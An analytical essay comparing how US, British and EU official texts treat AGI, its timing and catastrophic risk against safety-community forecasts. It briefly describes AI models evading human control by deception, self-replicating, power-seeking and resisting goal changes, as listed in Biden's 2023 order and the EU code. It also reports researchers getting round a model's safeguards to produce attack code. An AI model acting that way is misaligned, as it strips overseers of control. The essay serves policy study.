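# How governments, state media and international organisations describe AGI, its timing and its catastrophic risks

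## What is being compared, and what would count as convergence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. For decades, researchers, novelists and a few worried philosophers discussed it, while governments treated AI as an industry to promote or as a source of biased decisions and lost privacy. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, presidents, ministries, party journals and United Nations officials have begun to discuss AGI. Some also discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, and the chance that it leads to catastrophe.

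The people who first raised that possibility make up the safety community: the researchers, institutes and funders whose main concern is severe risk from advanced AI. The question is whether official bodies have come to share its view. An official body here is a government, ruling party, state media outlet, regulator or intergovernmental organisation speaking in its own name. Convergence is hard to judge partly because the key words each have several meanings. The community's views have also changed a lot since 2022, so an official text can end up closer to the community's 2022 views and further from its current ones. Finally, a sentence in a law is a different kind of evidence from the same sentence in a speech.

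### The vocabulary

Some researchers doubt that "AGI" refers to anything definite. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites a long line of critics who dispute the scientific standing of claims about AGI, and others who dispute its two ingredients, intelligence and generality. Official writers mostly avoid the question by defining the term loosely or leaving it undefined. Two official usages add to the confusion. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and since autumn 2026 US officials have used "superintelligence" for advanced AI in general.

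Transformative AI is AI that changes society and the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it is human-like. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea from I. J. Good in 1966 through Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil to the singularity, a point after which AI-driven change is too fast for people to predict or follow.

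A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, and an existential risk is a catastrophic risk that threatens human survival or humanity's long-term future. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A timeline is a statement, with or without a probability, of when a given level of AI will arrive.

### Why a definition moves a date by decades

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in current use. The one in OpenAI's charter sets a fairly low bar, requiring systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter one requires AI to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Other researchers score AI on ten domains from the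 psychology of intelligence, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Others define AGI by its effects, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) used a different test, in which an AI has to pass as human under hostile questioning, against a competitor who is in the top 5% of people and can consult experts.

The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of a large group of AI researchers, the median forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and of labour being fully automated by 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile, since a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. Employers would still have to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for that. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that respondents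 may picture people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, or may not have thought hard about the questions. It is sceptical of the exact numbers, and I think that is right, because Sarma and colleagues find that rewording a question without changing the definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

Even the RAND review defines "high-level machine intelligence", the milestone the survey dates to 2047, in two different ways. In one place it means machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another it means machines that do most professions as well as a typical human. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and RAND staff checked it. Anyone who cites 2047 from the review without the survey's own wording could attach the date to the second, much weaker definition.

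Some disagreements disappear once forecasters say which stage they mean. Sarma and colleagues separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used in products and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In RAND exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

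### The safety community and its quarrels

The community includes nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for AI Safety and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. It also includes the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and many employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. Many people in the community now believe that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives (Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). Each belief is about both direction and speed, and a person can accept the direction while doubting the speed.

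The members disagree about how high the risk is and what to do about it. Writing for MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They want governments to intervene aggressively. Others put the risk at about one in ten and work inside the companies to try to lower it.

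Outsiders often miss this division. Oldenburg and Papyshev sort the AI risk debate into three camps: people who fear extinction, accelerationists who want AI development unrestrained, and critical scholars who focus on present harms such as bias and surveillance. They argue that all three treat AI's path as fixed, and that this narrows the policies governments consider. But they read only one manifesto per camp, and they use MIRI's to represent everyone who fears extinction. It poorly describes researchers who think careful work can change the odds.

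Worry alone no longer marks a person as a member either. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026) reports that foreign-policy experts agreed on little except that governments are failing to keep pace with AI.

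### Dates and odds, from 2022 to 2026

Around 2022, the community typically expected transformative AI in about two decades. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the most influential, estimated when there would be enough computing power to match reference points such as the human brain. Its median was about 2050, and in August 2022 Cotra revised her own median to about 2040. AI researchers at large gave a later date, with a median of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence in a 2022 survey.

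Estimates of the risk varied more than the dates did. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next century. In 2022 Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, raised his estimate of the risk by 2070 from 5% to more than 10%. That year the Forecasting Research Institute also ran a four-month tournament, which Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions, were rewarded for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. After four months of argument, the median AI specialist still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

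By late 2026 the earliest forecast dates had moved much closer. The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The LessWrong post *a visualization of changing agi timelines* records that the group's members moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up its coding AIs had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

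Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of progress that fast by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They published in a hurry and say there may be errors in the modelling. One report moved their forecast this far, so the next could move it back, though several of their simpler extrapolations also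 point to 2027 or 2028.

The risk figures appear to have changed less. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at 10%, assuming a lack of proper safeguards, and that he considers current risks low. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives a higher figure without that condition. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". One in ten was also a familiar figure in 2022, but Ord's estimate covered a century rather than the decade Hubinger's covers.

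Public numbers can also differ from private ones. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, saying that if he were advising governments he would put the risk at 10% within twenty years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. An official who repeats the 10% is matching the figure Hinton would give governments, which is lower than his own estimate.

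### The outside panel, and its record

The Forecasting Research Institute also polls a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

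Those years assume that the panel reaches agreement before 2100, which the median expert and the median superforecaster each thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the year by which the median expert gives a 50% chance of agreement is later, about 2057 if one interpolates between the published quartiles.

Definitions explain only part of the gap between 2050 and 2027. The panel's question adds commercial sale, a cost cap and the agreement of a majority, all of which push the date back. But it requires less skill than the AI Futures group's definition, under which a white-collar AI has to beat the top experts. The AI Futures group still thinks its version could well arrive before 2028, while the panel gives its own version only a one-in-four chance by 2039, so the two groups also disagree about how AI will develop.

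The panel's experts gave a combined 70% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society will rank with that of electricity, agriculture or the rise of humans. A government that compares AI to electricity and never mentions AGI is therefore close to mainstream expert opinion.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own as a member of the panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026; they reached 94% by September. More than a thousand AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024, gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a long-open mathematics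 problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

That is good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show that 2027 is right. The forecasts that missed were mostly about benchmarks and company revenue. The prediction that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now was correct, and the panel's definition of AGI falls somewhere between those two kinds of question. The panel also answered before the advances of the summer and autumn.

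### Agreement is not accuracy

An official text that moves towards the safety community's views is moving towards one side of an ongoing argument. The best-developed rival position is in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). It builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that classed AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, however large its effects.

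In 2026 the three accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of change is limited by how fast people and organisations can adapt. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful work is to make trials faster while keeping them safe. They think many AI executives ignore such bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics when they treat slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe. They want a broad set of defences centred on society's resilience, with model alignment as one part.

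Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures group mainly about whether AI can automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues say that most tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and that AI does much worse on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. Lifland and colleagues rely on signs that AI is already accelerating work inside a leading company. For a while, AI could speed up such a company's work and still do poorly on open-ended tasks, if most of that work is easy to check.

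A ministry whose documents discuss jobs, hospitals and resilience but not superintelligence may be unaware of the safety community's arguments, or it may know them and side with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan.

### How much an official text weighs

Official texts can be roughly ranked by authority. Laws rank highest because legislators vote for them, courts enforce them, and their wording has survived attempts to remove it. A national strategy binds ministries and budgets until the government changes its mind or loses office. Agency guidance is often voluntary, so its writers can describe extreme risks in detail with few political consequences.

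A leader's speech shows what the leader is willing to say to a particular audience, and the next speech can reverse it. A signed essay in a party journal shows that the editors consider the view acceptable, but that does not make it policy. A commissioned report ranks last as evidence of a government's position, because the government pays for it but the opinions in it are the writers' own. This order varies by country. In China, officials study the top leader's speeches as instructions, and such a speech can outrank a ministry's guidance.

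The state and the safety community overlap. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government offices, but they do much the same testing as METR and recruit from the same small pool. Paul Christiano, for example, became head of AI safety at the American office in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Yoshua Bengio signed the safety community's best-known public warning and leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government publishes.

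When one of these bodies warns of loss of control, the community is partly repeating its own views. A government's decision to fund the body is evidence about that government, but the body's wording is much weaker evidence until the same words appear in a law, a budget or a finance ministry's forecast.

### Five questions

The same five questions apply to any text: does it name AGI or something beyond it, give a date for it, explain how it could cause harm, state how severe the harm could be, and draw a conclusion for policy?

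The Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, published in May 2023, is a good first case because it is a single sentence. Its signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI argues for the same worry at greater length and addresses many questions that the statement leaves open.

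| Question | Statement on AI Risk (2023) | Bensinger and colleagues (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI or beyond? | No, only "AI" | Yes, superintelligence |
| A date? | None | Possible within a year or two; moderately surprising if still two decades away |
| A mechanism? | None | AI that pursues the wrong goals and overpowers people |
| A severity? | Extinction | Extinction, as the expected outcome |
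| A policy consequence? | A rank among global priorities, with no measure attached | Governments should halt or strictly control development |

Much of the Statement's broad appeal comes from leaving these questions unanswered. People who fear a runaway superintelligence could sign it, as could people who fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, whether they expect AGI in 2027 or 2127. An official text can therefore repeat the Statement word for word without accepting any timeline, so counting mentions of "extinction" may record agreement that doesn't exist.

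Shared words are not enough to show convergence. The same body must change its answer to one of the five questions in the community's direction, in texts of similar authority. The comparison needs the community's 2022 answers as well as its current ones. For example, a finance ministry that had no date for AGI in 2022 and now plans for it around 2040 matches Cotra's old estimate, which is thirteen years later than the AI Futures group's new one. The community also may not have caused the change, since governments and safety researchers react to the same incidents and new models.

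One hypothesis is that official writers have changed the words they use for risk more than what they say about dates or remedies. It would be wrong if laws and strategies turned out to contain timelines, or measures to slow development, that were absent in 2022. Policy proposals matter most for coordination between states, because two governments can both warn of extinction, yet one may conclude that everybody should slow down and the other that it should build AGI first.

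## Strategies and laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union

In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, the White House published a report that discussed superintelligent machines and human extinction. In 2021 the British government said it took the risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously. These two texts are the baseline for judging whether later strategies and laws have moved towards the safety community's views. On some of the five questions, the two texts went further than almost anything since.

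### Two texts from before ChatGPT

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, defined AGI in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by human-level ability across all cognitive tasks, and also called it General AI. The council described how an "intelligence explosion" might follow, including a dystopian version in which humans would be out of control of their destiny "at best and extinct at worst". In a footnote, it added that such an explosion might be unlikely or even impossible, and that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually after passing the human level.

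The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts, that General AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In their covering letter, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that human-level machines were "very unlikely" within twenty years, that is, before 2036. The council cited estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away, and a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents gave General AI at least a 50% chance by 2040. It also cited a review of 95 predictions made from 1950 to 2012, most of which had put General AI within the next twenty years, and warned of a long history of excessive optimism.

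The council concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems AI already causes, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities. That argument depends heavily on AGI being decades away, in which case working on today's problems is sensible preparation on either view. If AGI might be two years away, people who fear it will want licensing or a halt, and people who don't will think both pointless.

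The safety community liked the report. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" because the White House had acknowledged the debate and recommended long-term research. MIRI now asks for a halt or strict controls, which go far beyond the policy it welcomed in 2016.

The council had also asked AI researchers how a government could tell that General AI was getting close. Some suggested watching for success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that can do all the routine cleaning in a house. Others suggested watching for a single method that did the work of several, or for progress in transfer learning, where a system uses what it learned on one task to learn another faster. The council's example was a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write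 poetry in Russian. Large language models now do all of that, while the housecleaning robot has taken longer to develop.

The council wanted one of its subcommittees to track such milestones and report to senior officials, and companies to warn the government when a milestone was near. It also warned that competition could make laboratories more secretive and monitoring harder.

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, from September 2021, is much briefer on the subject. Ministers wrote that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The safety community calls an AI "non-aligned" if its goals differ from what people want. The ministers gave no date beyond "long term" and did not explain how the harm would come about, describing it only as "unforeseeable changes" for Britain and the world. The next paragraph covers deepfakes, misinformation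 and attacks on infrastructure.

Ministers attached actions to the sentence. The Office for AI, a policy unit, would coordinate an assessment of long-term AI risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. Officials would monitor AI progress more closely and work with the security services on "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". None of these actions imposed a duty on developers. In the same chapter, ministers promised a "pro-innovation" position on regulation and listed removing existing rules as one option.

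### An American reporting duty and its repeal

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, creates a legal category called the "dual-use foundation model" and does not name AGI. The category covers models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), can be used in many settings, and are good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

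The drafters gave three examples of such tasks. Two were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automating cyberattacks, both familiar concerns in arms control and cybersecurity. The third was "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation. The wording does not specify whether the evader is a model hiding something from its developers, which is the safety community's worry, or a person using a model to get past a supervisor. A later clause suggests that it is the model, because it required companies that tested their models for "self-replication or propagation" to report the results until the government issued its own testing guidance.

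The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report their training plans, their protection of model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model) and the results of their safety tests. Until the department chose better criteria, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second also had to report. A cluster of that size would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under twelve days at full capacity.

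The 2016 council had asked companies to keep the government informed, and Biden ordered them to. His order does not mention AGI, when it might arrive, or extinction, so its language is further from the safety community's than that of the 2016 report, but it did much more. It did not require companies to get a licence, so a company that reported an alarming test result had met its reporting duty and could carry on training.

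In October 2024 Biden followed it with a national security memorandum on AI. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, the testing office in the Commerce Department, the industry's main contact for voluntary tests. Testers were to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models with such capabilities. The last of these comes close to recursive self-improvement, but the memorandum lists it as one hazard among several. Much of the rest is about keeping America's lead and bringing AI into military and intelligence work.

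President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, according to statutory notes reprinted by the legal website CustomsMobile. The duty it imposed had lasted less than fifteen months. Another order that month made "global AI dominance" the national policy and called for an AI Action Plan.

### Britain since 2023

In March 2023 the British government published the white paper that its 2021 strategy had promised for early 2022. The paper left existing regulators to oversee AI by applying five general principles, without a new law. It gave existential risk from AGI as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk that a central government team would monitor.

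In an October 2023 paper on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), the UK government argued that a model's risks depend on its capabilities and how people use it, not on how many tasks it can do as well as a person. A model could therefore be disruptive or dangerous without being AGI. The paper offered five scenarios for 2030 instead of a forecast. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from badly controlled future systems, but noted that many experts considered this very unlikely.

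That argument is good, and it weakens the first of the five questions as a test. An official who accepts it has a reason to stop writing about AGI while still sharing the safety community's concerns. The argument also makes the date of AGI matter less, since a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whenever it arrives.

The British government's spending changed more clearly than its language. In April 2023 it set aside an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. In July 2025 the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, although the change of name had looked like a retreat from safety work.

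Legislation has been slower in Britain. In February 2024 the government wrote that every country would eventually need binding rules for AI, once the risks were better understood. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is mainly about growth, and its most prominent date is 2030, the target for a twentyfold increase in publicly owned AI computing power. The target is weak evidence of when the government expects AGI, because a government that expected it before 2030 might well want the computers too.

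### The European Union's duty to assess loss of control

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, but had no rules for general-purpose models. The member states and the European Parliament added such rules during the negotiations, and after ChatGPT's success they became one of the main subjects of dispute. The Act became law in 2024.

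The EU's AI Act describes extreme risks in recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs in the preamble that guide how courts read the binding articles. The recital lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious harm to public health and safety. It then lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", help with weapons and cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Much of that list follows a code that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The recital does not name AGI or give a date.

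The Act's binding articles give the list some legal force. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

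Companies may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It lists deception, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed among the possible sources of loss of control. Independent experts drafted the code, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of their working groups, so the wording comes partly from the AI safety community. But the Commission and the member states then assessed the code as adequate, which makes it much better evidence of an official view than an expert report would be.

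Two of the code's commitments are evidence against the hypothesis that official texts have changed their words for risk more than their dates or remedies. Signatories must estimate when they expect to build a model that crosses into a higher tier of risk than any they already have, and must explain their assumptions. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution. They may also develop, release or use a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, which is a conditional promise to stop. The 2021 draft had nothing like either commitment.

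The value of that promise depends on the criteria for what is acceptable, which each company writes for itself. The Commission's AI Office can question these criteria, but a company racing its rivals has reason to set them loosely. Meta refused to sign the code, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but can propose another way of doing so.

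### AGI as something to win

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, put AGI first in its annual recommendations. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI, a reference to the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. It also wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for the supplies they need.

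The commission gave no date and described no danger from AGI itself, but worried that China would build it first. The case for a race assumes that whoever builds AGI can control it and will gain a lasting advantage. Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI reject the first assumption, so they think a faster American programme would only make the catastrophe happen sooner. Other people in the safety community have some sympathy for an American lead because a leader could use its extra time to work on safety, but the recommendation made no provision for this.

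An executive order of November 2025, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a "race for global technology dominance" in AI. It borrows the commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project but does not mention AGI. Instead, the Department of Energy is to build a computing platform, train models on federal scientific data and use them to speed up research.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, but the race it describes is for leadership in AI generally, not for AGI in particular. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a later summary of the administration's record, describes the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations". That is a fair account of its priorities, but safety researchers welcomed parts of the plan. It acknowledges that nobody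 understands the inner workings of the most advanced systems well. It recommends research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on control, and calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks.

Congress was more willing to write "AGI" into law. The US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for systems more advanced than existing ones, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and analyse when and how such systems might develop. It must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and how to defend against it.

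The committee's strategy must also address how people can override AI through technical or other controls, and set limits that keep "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical". Congress did not define AGI, as the legal analysis site Lawfare points out, so the officers will have to choose a definition before making a forecast, and that choice could change their answer by decades. Their report, which will have a public version, is due by 31 January 2027 and could be the first official American estimate since 2016 of when AGI will arrive.

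In July 2025 the US Senate's *S2604* (2025) proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". By December the name used "Futures" instead, but AGI remained in the committee's list of duties. The statute includes no explanation for the change, though legislators may have thought the old title too narrow or too strange.

### Two models under export control

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order told agencies to harden their systems and created a voluntary process for companies and the government to work together on releasing frontier models.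 It has the same legal rank as Biden's executive order on advanced AI, but it invites companies to cooperate instead of requiring them to report.

Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took a much more forceful step and restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models by letter. The government did not publish the letter (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026), but journalists obtained it, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice,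 so it switched the models off for everyone.

Lutnick said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). News Times reports that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Six days later, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) asked the department for the factual basis for the restrictions. According to press reports cited by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department acted because an American company had told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code.

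Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick's legal grounds were a power over emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. If the letter controls the models themselves, the department would be treating an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. The department had advised companies for years that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export, and a bill to change that was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

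The export controls did not last long. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and let the company release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, the Commerce Department ended the controls altogether (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). Meanwhile, at the government's request, another developer had released its newest models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

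Eighteen days is a short time, but no other American measure described here took a frontier model off the market. The known contents of the letter do not mention AGI, loss of control or a timeline. The administration had repealed a duty to report, but it went further than its predecessor once it saw a specific danger, that of foreigners misusing a cyberweapon. The letter set a precedent of a kind for people in the safety community who want releases to require government approval. It does much less for those who fear AI research running out of control inside a company, because American staff could have kept using the models, without a licence, to build better ones.

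### The answers side by side

| Text | AGI or beyond? | A date? | A mechanism? | A severity? | A policy consequence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Yes, defined | Not for "at least decades" | Self-improving machines escape control | Extinction at worst | Little change; watch milestones |
| UK government, 2021 | Yes, "non-aligned" | "Long term" | None explained | "Unforeseeable changes" | Assess risks, monitor progress |
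| White House, October 2023 | No | None | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control | Serious risk to security or health | Duty to report, revoked in 2025 |
| UK government, October 2023 | Yes, as a debate | Scenarios for 2030 | Dangerous capabilities | Existential threat not ruled out | Testing institute |
| US memorandum, October 2024 | No | None | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous harm | Threat to national security | Voluntary tests |
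| EU AI Act and code, 2024–2025 | No | Companies must estimate | Loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Major accidents, harm to public health | Assess, reduce, hold back if unacceptable |
| US-China commission, November 2024 | Yes, defined | None | China gets there first | Not stated | Fund a race to AGI |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No | None | Poorly understood models, misuse | National security risk | Deregulate, build, test |
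| US Congress, December 2025 | Yes, undefined | Committee must forecast | Use by adversaries, weak human oversight | Not stated | Plan for adoption and defence |
| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | No | None | Foreign military intelligence gets the models | "Unacceptable risk" | Licence for every foreign user |

Only the 2016 report answers all five questions, and on the last it concludes that little should change. Biden's order and the EU's rules, the later texts that impose real duties, describe loss of control without mentioning AGI. The two American texts since 2022 that name AGI come from the commission and Congress. The commission's is entirely about rivalry with China, and Congress's is partly about it. If more official documents in Washington mention AGI, the reason could therefore as easily be greater interest in building it first as greater fear of it.

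None of the three governments has replaced the 2016 estimate with one of its own in these texts. But the EU's code now requires companies to make forecasts, and Congress has ordered generals to do the same. Officials would be unlikely to ask for forecasts they thought were pointless, so this brings them somewhat closer to the safety community, though much less than adopting a date would.

### Duties, money and private belief

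A strategy is good evidence of what a government has decided to do, including which ministry is responsible, how much money it gets, what companies must do and what happens if they don't. These differences are easy to miss when the language is similar. Biden's order and the national security memorandum both listed weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous misbehaviour, but developers could lawfully decline the memorandum's tests and not the order's reports. Britain's £100 million for a taskforce in 2023 is likewise stronger evidence of concern than the sentence it published on the subject in 2021.

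Silence about superintelligence in official texts is poor evidence of what officials privately believe, partly for legal reasons. Lutnick's letter had to name a risk that export law recognises, and foreign military intelligence is one. The law has no category for a model that escapes its developer's control, so an official who feared that would probably have had to write much the same letter. Committees and negotiators also cut words that might lose them support.

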